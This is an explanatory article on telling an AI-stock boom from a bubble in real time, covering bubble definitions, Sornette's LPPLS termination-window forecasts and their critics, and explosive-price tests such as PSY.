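# Telling an AI stock boom from a bubble in real time, and testing forecasts of when it will end

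## What a bubble diagnostic claims to do

In a financial bubble, people pay more for an asset than its future income can justify because they expect to resell it at a higher price. The standard examples are Dutch tulip bulbs in the 1630s, shares of the Mississippi and South Sea companies in 1719 and 1720, and internet shares in the years up to March 2000. The Mississippi and South Sea shares rose about tenfold within months and then lost between 70% and 90% of their peak value, according to *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Historians can easily identify a bubble after it collapses. A bubble diagnostic is a rule for identifying one earlier, using only the prices and other data available at the time. Some researchers also try to forecast when a bubble will end, by giving a range of dates and the probability that the end falls within it.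 The rise since late 2022 in the shares of companies that build or supply artificial intelligence (AI) is a current case for both.

### Booms, bubbles and fundamental value

A *boom* is a fast, large rise in price, whatever its cause. Everyday speech doesn't distinguish booms from bubbles, and neither did the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who in 1978 defined a bubble as a rapid and unsustainable rise that eventually implodes. It is hard to tell from a price chart whether a rise was unsustainable. A price may rise because one event raises demand and later fall because an unrelated event lowers it, and its chart can look just like that of a mania.

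Booms also do not reliably end in busts. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) found 40 cases since 1928 in which a US industry's shares returned at least 100% over two years, both outright and after subtracting the market's return, excluding recoveries from earlier slumps. In 21 of these cases, prices fell by at least 40% at some point in the next two years. In the other 19, shares returned 46% on average over those next two years.

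Economists therefore tend to define a bubble by the level of the price rather than its path. *Fundamental value* is the present value of the cash that investors expect an asset to pay its owners, such as dividends from a share or rent from a house, discounted for delay and risk. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) defines a *bubble* as a price that exceeds fundamental value because holders expect to sell at a still higher price. Under this definition, a bubble could in principle inflate slowly or never burst.

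The formula follows from asking what a buyer gets. Someone who buys a share today and sells it in a year receives a dividend and the resale price, so today's price should equal those two sums, discounted at the return that investors require. Next year's buyer reasons the same way about the year after. Repeating the step many times leaves today's price equal to the discounted dividends up to some distant date, plus the discounted price that investors expect at that date. If this last piece dwindles to nothing as the date recedes, the price equals fundamental value. If it does not, the remainder is the bubble:

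$$P_t = F_t + B_t, \qquad F_t = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{E_t[D_{t+i}]}{(1+R)^i}$$

Here $P_t$ is the price at time $t$, $F_t$ the fundamental value, $B_t$ the bubble term, $D$ the payouts, $R$ the required return per period, and $E_t$ the expectation given information available at time $t$. The price equals discounted expected payouts plus a possible bubble term.

The bubble term pays no dividend, so its holders can earn their return only if it grows, at rate $R$ on average. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson showed in 1982 that if the bubble survives each period with probability $\pi$, it must grow by a factor of $(1+R)/\pi$ in the periods when it survives, to compensate holders for the risk that it bursts. With a required return of 0.5% a month and a 5% monthly chance of bursting, the bubble term must grow by about 5.8% in every month that it lasts. Holding the bubble can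 be rational, since each holder earns a fair expected return.

### Why nobody can observe the bubble term

The price $P_t$ is public, but the fundamental value $F_t$ depends on payouts that may be decades away and on investors' unstated required return. The bubble component $B_t$ is the difference, $P_t - F_t$. *Why Bubbles Occur* gives the example of a house, whose fundamental value depends on rents in its location 20, 50 or 100 years from now.

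A small disagreement about future growth can produce a large disagreement about what a share is worth. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and investors require a return of 8% a year. The share is worth $25 if payouts then grow by 4% a year forever, and $50 if they grow by 6%. At a market price of $50, an analyst who expects 4% growth thinks the price is twice what it should be, while one who expects 6% sees no bubble. Two percentage points is a modest disagreement about a young technology, whose revenue is mostly in the future.

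Every bubble test also tests a model of value. If prices exceed the model's estimate, either there is a bubble or the model is wrong, and it may be impossible to tell which from the data alone. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. In *Econometric Tests of Asset Price Bubbles*, Gurkaynak (2011) surveyed the statistical literature and concluded that for each paper that finds a bubble, another fits the same data equally well without one.

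One way to shrink the problem is to look for assets whose value is plain. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler likes the example of a fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which owned no Cuban assets. It had long sold for 10 to 15 percent less than the securities it held. When President Obama announced warmer relations with Cuba, the price jumped to 70 percent more than those securities were worth. Few assets have a value that is this easy to check, and AI companies do not.

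Another approach is to study how prices grow instead of how high they are. Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, argues that a bubble term makes prices explosive, meaning they grow ever faster in money terms, and that explosive growth in expected dividends is implausible for a whole market. Explosive prices without explosive dividends would then be strong evidence of a bubble. He makes an exception for individual shares, including some technology shares of the 1990s, whose expected profits may really have grown explosively. This exception matters for AI, because real technological gains can set off a false alarm.

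### Two claims from Zurich

On 2 November 2009 the Financial Crisis Observatory, a research group at the university ETH Zurich under the physicist Didier Sornette, began what it called the Financial Bubble Experiment. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, set out two hypotheses:

- **H1:** bubbles can be diagnosed in real time, before they end.
- **H2:** probabilistic forecasts can bracket the end of a bubble, with a reliability better than chance.

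The group qualified its claim of "better than chance" by adding that this "remains to be quantified". It also conceded that it would have liked to define success precisely beforehand. This is a serious gap because the group counts either a crash or a mere levelling-off of growth as the end of a bubble, so a forecaster can find an end in many price charts.

The Zurich group did guard against another kind of self-deception. Researchers who try a method on past data know what happened, and they keep adjusting the method as they test it. The group instead fixed its forecasts in advance. It published a digital fingerprint of each forecast document, a string of characters that changes if anybody edits the file, and released the document about six months later. The first results were mixed.

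In the experiment's second volume, Sornette and colleagues (2010) compared H1 to diagnosing a cancer and H2 to forecasting how long the patient has left. They also treated the two separately in practice: in May 2010 they named seven assets as bubbles but gave end dates for only four. For the Nasdaq index, one of the four, the middle 60% of their estimated end dates ran from 5 July to 12 August 2010, and the middle 90% from 28 May to 19 August. Ranges like these are *termination windows*. The percentages describe how widely the estimates spread, and only a long record of forecasts can establish whether bubbles end inside a 60% window 60% of the time.

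A diagnostic could identify a bubble without predicting when it will end. In the Blanchard and Watson example, somebody who knew for certain that the bubble existed could say that it had a 46% chance of bursting within a year. That chance would stay the same for as long as the bubble survived, so the forecaster would never get closer to a date. Brunnermeier describes another reason real bubbles may be hard to date. Professional investors notice the overpricing one after another, none of them knows how many others have noticed, and each gains by staying in until the rest are about to sell. Unimportant news can then set off the collapse because everybody sees it at once.

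A bubble diagnosis need not include an end date. For example, Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reports that Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, estimated a 70% chance that the US stock market was in an AI bubble as of November 2026. Lamont did not say when it would end.

It could also be possible to forecast when a boom will end without diagnosing a bubble, much as a life insurer can estimate remaining years from age and smoking habits without examining the applicant. The count by Greenwood and colleagues gives roughly even odds of a crash within two years of a very large run-up, and it requires no estimate of fundamental value. Such a forecast therefore doesn't establish whether the price was ever too high.

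### Fama's objection

The economist Eugene Fama, who developed the efficient market hypothesis that prices reflect all available information, doubts that anyone can reliably identify bubbles. In his 2013 Nobel lecture, he took the common meaning of "bubble" to be an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He called the word "treacherous" because he found no reliable evidence that price declines are ever predictable.

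Fama put the point more plainly in a June 2016 discussion with Thaler for Chicago Booth Review. He said a systematic way of identifying bubbles has to predict some ending, and that every test that had tried to do so had failed: "statistically, people have not come up with a way of identifying bubbles". When Thaler defined a bubble as a price above a rational valuation, Fama replied, "That's great, but what's the test of that?" He thinks people identify bubbles mostly in hindsight. CIO's *You Can’t Spot a Bubble, So Don’t Even Try, Says Eugene Fama* recounts a story he has used to make the point, in which some Stanford professors picked out the bubbles in charts of farm prices and then learned that the data were random.

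Fama defines a bubble as having a predictable end, so for him H1 can be true only if something like H2 is. Engsted objects that this definition excludes the kind of bubble in the formula above, which can exist and burst without its end being predictable. Finding no predictable declines therefore does not rule out such a bubble. Greenwood and colleagues agree with Fama that a sharp rise in an industry's shares does not, on average, lead to unusually low returns, but they find that it makes a crash much more likely. Average returns can still be decent because the industries that keep rising make up for those that collapse.

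Both replies seem right, but neither answers Fama's request for a test. Sohn and Sornette, two ETH Zurich researchers who are not on Fama's side, accept that bubbles largely remain "a fuzzy word" without a solid operational definition. To meet his request, a diagnostic has to be a rule that somebody writes down before the outcome and that can turn out wrong.

### AI shares in early December 2026

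The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, closed at 7,297 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was about 79% above its close of about 4,080 on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted more toward technology, more than doubled over the same period, from about 11,470 to 24,187. Three companies, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, made up over 21% of the S&P 500 in October, according to Prior (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. The "Magnificent Seven" (those three plus Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) fell sharply early in 2026 but were back at a record by late September, according to McIntyre's *Magnificent Seven Hit All Time High* (2026).

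Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November. The day before, Lichtenberg had reported three conditions that would move Lamont from putting the chance of a bubble at 70% to saying outright that there is one. The first was a successful Anthropic listing, and the second was a wave of hundreds of smaller listings. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

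The S&P 500 also lost about 2.6% in November, even though the last full week of the month was its best in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). On 4 December the index fell 1.47% and Nvidia 7.81%, after reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion was nearly 20% short of an internal target. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) traced the unease to doubts about whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centers. In the formula, these are doubts about $F_t$. Prices would fall on such news whether or not there was a bubble term to shrink, so a one-day fall like this is little help in telling whether there was a bubble.

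### Three kinds of diagnostic

Researchers can apply three main kinds of diagnostic to a market like this. The first counts how often past run-ups of similar size ended in a crash, and adjusts the odds for features such as heavy issuance of new shares. The second, explosive-price tests, checks whether a price has grown faster than a random walk would allow. A random walk is a series whose next step nobody can predict from its past. The third, accelerating-price models, is used by the Zurich group, which fits the price with a curve that steepens towards a finite date and cannot continue beyond it. The group takes that date as the most likely end of the bubble.

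## Fitting an accelerating-price model to get a window of end dates

The Zurich group gets its termination windows from the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model, which Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette developed in the late 1990s. In this model, prices grow faster than exponentially and oscillate more and more quickly as a finite date, the *critical time*, approaches. Many older papers call the model LPPL.

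The LPPLS model extends the bubble of Blanchard and Watson, in which a 5% monthly chance of bursting required the bubble term to grow by about 5.8% a month. If the chance rose to 10%, the bubble term would have to grow by 11.7% a month, and at 20%, by 25.6%. A bubble that becomes steadily more likely to burst therefore accelerates. Forecasters who use the model start from an accelerating price and work out when the risk of a crash will peak.

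### Imitation and crash risk

Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette modelled a market with rational traders and "noise traders", the latter of whom copy one another. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know about Log Periodic Power Laws* (Geraskin and Fantazzini, 2011) explains the model step by step. At each step, a noise trader adds up the positions of the people they know, multiplies the total by an imitation strength $K$, and adds a random impulse of their own. They buy if the result is positive and sell if it is negative. While $K$ is small, the random impulses dominate, and buyers and sellers roughly cancel out. As $K$ nears a critical value, large groups start to take the same side, and a small piece of news can tip the whole market. Physicists use the same equation to explain how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours.

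If most noise traders try to sell at once, the price crashes. The *hazard rate* $h(t)$ is the probability per day that the crash happens at time $t$, given that it has not happened yet. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette assume that imitation strengthens smoothly until it reaches the critical value, and that the hazard rate rises with it. Brée and Joseph object in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) that the three do not justify either assumption.

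As in Blanchard and Watson's model, rational traders stay in the market only if the price rises fast enough to compensate them for the risk of a crash. If a crash would wipe out a fraction $\kappa$ of the price, the price has to grow at the rate $\kappa h(t)$ until then, where $h(t)$ is the hazard rate, so the price accelerates as the risk rises. Geraskin and Fantazzini also describe a version with feedback, in which confidence weakens and the hazard rate climbs as the price moves further from fundamental value. A crash is never certain, because the bubble may reach its critical time and fade away without one.

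### The seven parameters

Adding up this growth day by day gives the expected path of the price before any crash. Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, give a formula that shortens to:

$$E[\ln p(t)] = A + x^m\big[B + C\cos(\omega\ln x-\phi)\big], \qquad x = t_c-t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the price on day $t$, and $x$ is the number of days left until the critical time $t_c$. The formula uses the natural logarithm of the price, so equal steps correspond to equal percentage changes. The term with $B$ is the accelerating trend, and the term with $C$ adds the oscillations.

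| Parameter | What it sets | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| $t_c$ | The critical time | After the last data point |
| $A$ | The log price at the critical time | None |
| $B$ | The size of the rise towards $A$ | Below 0 |
| $m$ | How sharply growth speeds up | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $C$ | The size of the oscillations | Between −1 and 1 |
| $\omega$ | How quickly the oscillations shorten | 6 to 13 |
| $\phi$ | The oscillation's position in its cycle | None |

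Suppose that $A = 5$, $B = -0.05$ and $m = 0.5$, and that there are no oscillations ($C = 0$). A hundred days before the critical time, the log price is $5 - 0.05\sqrt{100} = 4.5$, which is a price of about 90. It then rises like this:

| Days before the critical time | Log price | Price | Growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.50 | 90 | 0.25% |
| 25 | 4.75 | 116 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 4.90 | 134 | 1.25% |
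| 1 | 4.95 | 141 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 5.00 | 148 | Infinite |

The log price gains 0.25 between 100 and 25 days before the critical time, and another 0.25 in the last 25 days. The formula's growth rate becomes infinite at the critical time, which is impossible for a real price, and after that the formula requires the square root of a negative number. The price must therefore start behaving differently by the critical time.

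If the exponent $m$ were 1, the log price would rise at a constant rate. If it rose from 4.5 to 5 over the same 100 days, it would gain 0.005 every day, and nothing would distinguish the critical time from any other date. The closer $m$ is to 1, the less the curve bends and the harder it is to estimate the critical time from the data.

The critical time is the most likely date for a crash, but the crash may well come earlier. If a crash would halve the price in the example above, the hazard rate would be 0.5% a day 100 days before the critical time and 1% a day 25 days before it. A bubble that had survived until 100 days before the critical time would have a 39% chance of crashing in the next 75 days, and only a 37% chance of reaching the critical time without a crash. Termination windows bracket the critical time, so many crashes would come before the window opened even if the model were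 exactly right and the estimate perfect.

The oscillations come from a more elaborate model of the market, in which traders form groups within groups. Each swing is shorter than the last by a constant factor, $e^{2\pi/\omega}$. With $\omega = 9$ the factor is about 2, so the peaks might fall 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 days before the critical time. Once the first few peaks are visible, their spacing gives a second way to estimate the end date. Sornette and Johansen argue in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that this improves the estimate a lot because the fit can "lock-in" on the oscillations.

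Filimonov and Sornette see the model as a way to avoid estimating fundamental value, which is difficult. They define a bubble as a period of faster-than-exponential growth, which anybody can look for in the price alone. But this differs from defining a bubble as a price above fundamental value. It would exclude a Blanchard and Watson bubble with a constant risk of bursting, which grows exponentially, and include the shares of a company whose profits really are growing faster and faster, the exception Engsted made for some technology shares.

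### From a price series to a window of dates

Sornette and colleagues described the procedure behind the windows that they issued in 2009 and 2010. It has five steps.

1. **Choose the sub-periods.** Nobody knows when a bubble began, so the group tries many start and end dates, 10 days apart. The sub-periods last between 110 and 1,500 days, and all of them end within the most recent month. For a price series that is long enough, this makes about 560 sub-periods.
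2. **Fit the formula to each one.** A computer looks for the seven parameters that bring the curve closest to the actual log prices.
3. **Filter the fits.** The group discards any fit whose parameters fall outside a set range, and keeps the assets with the strongest signs of the LPPLS pattern.
4. **Resample the residuals.** The residuals are the gaps between the fitted curve and the actual prices. The group uses them to make 10 artificial price series with similar noise, then fits the formula again to each. This shows how far the estimated end date would move if the noise had fallen differently.
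5. **Read off the window.** The group collects all the estimates of the critical time and reports the middle 90% of them (from the 5% to the 95% quantile) and the middle 60% (from the 20% to the 80% quantile).

In the last step, the group counts only the fits that put the end within six months of the latest price, so the percentages apply only to those fits. This makes the window look more certain than the full set of fits justifies. If half of the fits put the end two years away, the published window would not show it.

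The filter is important because the LPPLS formula has seven parameters, so a computer can fit it to any price series, bubble or not. Filimonov and Sornette took their limits for $m$ and $\omega$ from a large collection of past bubbles. They also reasoned that oscillations faster than the $\omega$ limits allow would follow the noise, while slower ones would blend into the trend.

### A more stable way to fit the model

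The computer fits the model by minimizing the sum of the squared residuals. Once $t_c$, $m$, $\omega$ and $\phi$ have values, a set of linear equations gives the best $A$, $B$ and $C$ exactly. But the computer has to find those four values by trial and error. The sum has many low points, and a program that only moves downhill stops at the first one it reaches, which may not be the lowest. To reduce this risk, researchers used searches such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate the best solutions so far. These don't guarantee the best fit either, so two researchers with the same data could get different end dates.

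Filimonov and Sornette removed most of the valleys with a little trigonometry. They split the oscillation into a cosine and a sine, which replaces $C$ and $\phi$ with two new parameters, $C_1 = C\cos\phi$ and $C_2 = C\sin\phi$:

$$E[\ln p(t)] = A + x^m\big[B + C_1\cos(\omega\ln x) + C_2\sin(\omega\ln x)\big]$$

The linear equations give four of the parameters, so the computer has to search for only three: $t_c$, $m$ and $\omega$. To test the method, they moved a six-month window through the Shanghai Composite index from July 1999 to May 2011 and tried critical times from 1 to 90 days ahead. They never found more than three valleys in the fitting error, and twenty downhill searches from random starting points were enough to find them all. Most of the windows that looked like bubbles had only one valley, and those with two or three were generally poor fits. *Universal Dynamics of Financial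 Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies the method to Iranian shares.

Filimonov and Sornette also suggested fixing the critical time at each candidate date, finding the best $m$ and $\omega$ for that date, and plotting how well the curve fits. The plot shows whether one date fits clearly better than the others. Their method makes the best fit easy to find, but that fit may be barely better than one with a critical time months later.

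### The confidence indicator

Sornette and others later proposed the LPPLS confidence indicator, which summarizes all the fits. *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market* (2021) defines it as the share of sub-periods whose fits pass the filters. Two of that study's filters check the oscillations. One requires the sub-period to contain at least 2.5 half-cycles, and the other requires a spectral test to find a regular rhythm in what remains after subtracting the trend.

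An indicator of 20% does not mean a 20% chance of a bubble, because the sub-periods overlap so much that they mostly repeat the same evidence. Two that end today and began 1,000 and 1,010 days ago share 99% of their prices. The indicator also depends on how far back the analyst looks. Lin, Ren and Sornette (2009), in *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals*, fitted the S&P 500 over periods that all ended on 30 September 1987, 19 days before the crash. With start dates from January 1980 onwards, 43 of 242 fits passed, or 18%. With start dates from March 1984 onwards, all 32 passed. They concluded that the bubble began around the start of 1984, which is reasonable, but an analyst could have reported either 18% or 100% on the same day.

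Counting oscillations is also not enough to show that they are real. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tested this on simulated data with the same formula. The count alone found an oscillating pattern in smooth accelerating curves and in pure noise, while a stricter combination of checks raised no false alarms on either. The stricter checks detected genuine oscillations in 85% of runs when they were 2% as large as the trend, and in every run when they were 5% or more. The study is about networks, and noise in markets may be harder to deal with.

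### How precisely prices can fix the end date

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, argue that the critical time is one of the hardest parameters to estimate from prices. They call the LPPLS formula "sloppy", in the technical sense that some combinations of its parameters hugely affect the fit and others barely matter. When they fitted it to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the 1987 crash, the most influential combination mattered at least a billion times more than the least influential. Moving the critical time, and shifting the phase $\phi$ to compensate, hardly changed how well the curve fitted. A tiny change in the data can therefore move the estimated critical time a long way. Brée and colleagues say that adding or removing a single day's price sometimes changes the verdict on whether there is a bubble.

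They then tested the best possible case. They made 1,000 artificial price series from the curve that fitted the 1987 bubble, and added noise about as strong as the real market's. The LPPLS model was exactly right for these series. The estimates of the critical time were correct on average from about 60 trading days before the end. But a real forecaster has only one series, and in a single series the standard deviation of the estimate was about half of the time remaining. With 60 days to go, the standard deviation would be 30 days. A 95% window would therefore run from today until 120 days from now, and the middle 80% from about 22 to 98 days. (Their paper gives a narrower 80% range, equivalent to 40 to 80 days, but only about half of the estimates would fall inside it.)

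Brée and colleagues chose the 1987 crash because the formula fits it better than other crashes, so they expected worse results elsewhere. Other researchers were publishing narrower windows than those found in this favourable case, so Brée and colleagues concluded that the published windows were very likely too narrow. They also questioned the practice of getting a window by varying the start and end dates of the data, because the spread of the resulting estimates may not match the real uncertainty about when the bubble will end.

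They also found little evidence that the fit locks on to the oscillations. When they fitted only the accelerating trend to real prices, their estimates of the critical time became only slightly less precise.

Estimates of the end date can differ widely even when they are fitted to the same prices. *Log-periodicity* (Grobys, 2025) compares three estimates for the 1987 crash, all from daily S&P 500 prices between January 1980 and December 1986. Sornette's put the critical time 158 trading days after the data ended (roughly August 1987), an earlier one by Grobys put it 294 days after (roughly the end of February 1988), and a new one put it 109 days after (roughly June 1987). The crash came after 202 days, on 19 October 1987. Sornette and Johansen could fairly object that ten months is too far ahead, since their own predictions used data ending within a few months of the critical time. But a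 window that works only near the end is less useful to anyone who needs time to act.

Grobys also fitted the model to monthly S&P 500 data from 1871 to 2022, starting the search from 500 random points. The 263 successful searches put the critical time anywhere from about two and a half years to 152 years, the maximum allowed, after the data ended. The typical fit was almost exactly as good as the best one. Grobys then made the plot that Filimonov and Sornette had suggested and found a broad, shallow trough, in which many different end dates fitted about equally well. The Zurich group does not fit the model to a century and a half of monthly data, but Brée and colleagues' argument implies such a trough.

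Brée and Joseph found the same problem in the Hong Kong bubble that ended in March 2000. The best fit put the critical time 290 days after the peak, and the next best put it 264 days after. The worst of the three fits, with an error only 5% larger than the best fit's, gave the closest date, nine days after the peak.

### False alarms on random prices

A good diagnostic should rarely find a bubble in random prices. Lin and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.2% for the LPPLS model, while Grobys found that a common check on the model's fits gives a false positive more than 80% of the time. These rates are compatible because they measure different things.

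Grobys studied a check that researchers often run after fitting the model. If the model is right, the price should keep returning to the fitted curve, so the residuals should stay near zero. If the price is just a random walk, the residuals might wander away from zero. Researchers look for this wandering with a unit-root test, comparing the result with a published table of critical values. If the test rejects wandering at the 1% level, they call the fit statistically significant.

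Grobys made 1,000 artificial price histories by drawing at random from the S&P 500's actual monthly returns, and another 1,000 from its daily returns. This keeps the typical size of the ups and downs but destroys any pattern over time. A sound test at the 1% level should have found about 10 significant fits in each set. This test found 848 in the monthly set, 828 in the daily set, and 810 in a further set made from gold futures prices. For the monthly data, Grobys also drew the returns in blocks, to preserve the way turbulent months cluster together, and reached the same conclusion.

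The published cutoffs are too lenient here because they are meant for raw data. The LPPLS curve is fitted by adjusting seven parameters to keep it close to the price, so the residuals stay near zero whether or not the model is right. Using the artificial random histories, Grobys found that the cutoff for the monthly data should have been −5.24 instead of −2.57, where more negative means stronger evidence. The real S&P 500 scored −3.23 on the monthly data, which was weaker than about 60% of the random histories. Its score on the daily data before the 1987 crash was weaker than about 81% of them. Only gold came close to significance, with about 6% of its random histories scoring as strongly.

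This means that many published claims of a significant LPPLS pattern need retesting. It doesn't prove that there was no bubble before October 1987. Grobys accepts that with the corrected cutoff, the test may be too weak to detect a short burst of acceleration late in the sample.

Lin and colleagues instead simulated 2,000 price series with a GARCH model, a standard statistical model in which calm and turbulent periods cluster. They set the model to resemble the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2008, fitted the LPPLS formula to each series, and counted how many fits passed the limits on the parameters. Two of the first 1,000 series passed, and one of the second 1,000. The 0.2% is the pass rate of this parameter filter, although they attribute it to "tests on residuals" in their abstract.

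Grobys forced every fit to stay within the limits from the start, so this filter could not reject any. Many would have failed Lin and colleagues' version of the filter. In more than half of the monthly fits, for example, the frequency $\omega$ was below that version's minimum of 6. So most rejections of random prices come from the parameter filter, and very few come from the residual test.

Lin and colleagues' own results point to the same conclusion. Their table reports that the residual test failed to rule out wandering in the simulated series 94.1% of the time at the 1% level, and 72.8% at the stricter 0.1% level. This can't be right as printed, because a stricter test should fail to rule it out more often. The false positive rate at the 1% level was 27% if they swapped the two rows, or 94% if they mislabelled the column, and either is far above the intended 1%.

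Grobys argues that the 0.2% false alarm rate may be too low because a GARCH model leaves out some features of real markets, such as how long turbulence lasts. Even if the rate is right, it applies to one fit on one series. The Zurich group said that it scanned thousands of series each week and fitted each one over hundreds of sub-periods. At a rate of 0.2%, 2,000 series with a single fit each would produce about four false alarms, and more fits per series would create more chances for one. Neither experiment is enough to work out the false alarm rate of the whole procedure.

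Lin and colleagues also compared the model with a random walk on real prices, in reply to a 2006 finding by Chang and Feigenbaum that a model of daily returns did better before the 1987 crash without the LPPLS pattern. They added a force that pulls the price back to the LPPLS curve. With this change, the S&P 500's returns from January 1984 to September 1987 were about 150 times more probable under the LPPLS model than under a random walk. But they had chosen the starting date from their own earlier fits, which favours their model. A version without oscillations also did at least as well, so the evidence supports the acceleration but not the log-periodic oscillations.

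### Back-tests on past crashes

Lin and colleagues then slid a window of 750 trading days along the S&P 500 from January 1950 to November 2008, in steps of 25 days. Of the 563 windows, 14 passed the filter, over ten times the rate in their random series. The 14 windows ended in 1987, 1994, 1997, 1998 and 1999, and Lin and colleagues say they all preceded well-known crashes.

Brée and colleagues dispute this. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks and counted 12 in the same period. Only two, in 1987 and 1998, followed one of the five alarms, so by their definition three alarms were false and the method missed ten crashes. The definition is a little too strict for the 1999 alarm, since the slump that began in 2000 was long but slow. But no window passed in the first 37 years of the data, so the method probably couldn't have caught most crashes under any reasonable definition.

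Brée and Joseph tested the model on the Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 25% within 60 weekdays of a peak that was the highest in a year, which gave 11 crashes. The fitted parameters were within the claimed ranges before only seven of them, even though Johansen and Sornette had set those ranges after studying past crashes, including eight of the 11. One of the seven began in October 2007, after those studies.

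Brée and Joseph also found that Johansen and Sornette had moved the start of the bubble for four of their eight Hong Kong crashes. The method was supposed to start from the lowest point since the previous crash, but they started two months after that low for the 1971 crash and more than three years after it for the 1978 crash. Johansen explained that the next bubble had not yet begun at the low point. This may well be true, but a forecaster would have had to judge it without knowing when the crash would come. The Zurich group later tried hundreds of start dates, which largely removes this choice.

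Some fitted curves contradict the theory. A hazard rate can't be negative, so the expected price should never fall during a bubble. Yet the fitted price fell at some point in 18 of the 30 fits that Johansen and Sornette had published. Researchers can rule out such fits by limiting the size of the oscillations, but the restricted model often fails to predict crashes. Brée and Joseph report that von Bothmer and Meister tested this restriction on the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000, using three-year windows. A crash followed within a year of 229 windows, and the restricted model predicted it in only 65 of them.

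The most direct reply to Fama is a back-test by Zhao and Sornette (2021), in *Bubbles for Fama from Sornette*. They calculated the confidence indicator using only the data available at each point. They then used superposed epoch analysis, which lines up many events on a shared key date and averages what came before and after. They report that the indicator timed changes in the price's behaviour very well, and that it did better when its value was higher. If the alarms were just noise, a higher value should not have helped.

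They found two kinds of outcome after prices accelerated. In one, the price crashed or had a large drawdown. In the other, the price had been catching up with a higher valuation, and it levelled off and stayed there. They suggest that mixing the two together is partly why earlier researchers failed to identify bubbles. They also argue that the plateaus are a puzzle for the efficient market hypothesis, because investors seem to take weeks or months to settle on the new price.

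Counting plateaus as successes makes the timing result easier to achieve, because only continued acceleration would then count against an alarm, and no price can accelerate for long. A price that catches up with a higher fundamental value and stays there was also not a bubble in the sense of a price above fundamental value, so the alarm was false for H1 even if the model timed the end of the rise perfectly. To answer Fama, a forecaster would need to say on the day of the alarm whether to expect a plateau or a fall.

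## Testing for explosive prices as new data arrive

Explosive-price tests measure only how fast the price has been growing, without the LPPLS model's curve or end date. One version is the PSY test, named after the economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it as the most widely used real-time bubble detector and say central banks around the world use it to monitor markets.

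### What makes a price explosive

A random walk is one case of an *autoregression*, an equation that predicts a series from its own previous value:

$$y_t = \mu + \delta y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the price (or its logarithm) at time $t$, $\mu$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the unpredictable change. The test is about $\delta$. Suppose a price is 10 points above its usual level and no news arrives for three years. If $\delta$ is 0.98 a month, the gap shrinks to about 5 points. If $\delta$ is 1, the series is a random walk and the gap stays at 10. If $\delta$ is 1.02, the gap grows to about 20, widening faster every month. Economists call this last case *explosive*.

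A Blanchard and Watson bubble makes a price explosive. Suppose the fundamental value stays at 100 while the bubble term grows by 5.8% a month. The price rises by 0.3% a month when the bubble term is 5, by 1.9% when it is 50, and by 4.8% when it is 500.

To estimate the coefficient, statisticians subtract the previous value from both sides, so that a random walk corresponds to zero:

$$\Delta y_t = \mu + \beta y_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i\,\Delta y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \beta = \delta - 1$$

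$\Delta y_t$ is the latest change. The sum includes the $k$ changes before it, which account for short-lived momentum that would otherwise distort the estimate of $\beta$. The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) statistic is the estimate of $\beta$ divided by its standard error.

Economists normally use this regression to look for a negative $\beta$, which means the series keeps returning to a stable level. The check on LPPLS residuals that Grobys criticised does this, using the left-hand tail of the statistic's distribution. A bubble test uses the right-hand tail, because an explosive price has a positive $\beta$. For a random walk, the statistic is typically around −1.6 and exceeds −0.1 only about 5% of the time, so even a value slightly above zero is unusual.

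### The 2011 test and the Nasdaq

Running the regression once over a whole sample can miss a bubble. The economist George Evans showed in 1991 that, over the full period, a price that shoots up and then collapses can look like one that returns to a stable level.

Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, tested for explosive prices repeatedly as the sample grew. They ran the regression on an initial stretch of data, then reran it each time they added a month, so each statistic used only the data available by that month. The test signaled explosive prices from the month the statistic first rose above a cutoff until it fell back below. The cutoff was barely above zero, about 0.02 after 400 months.

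The test found explosive growth in the Nasdaq from June 1995 to September 2000. It began well before December 1996, when Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, publicly wondered about "irrational exuberance".

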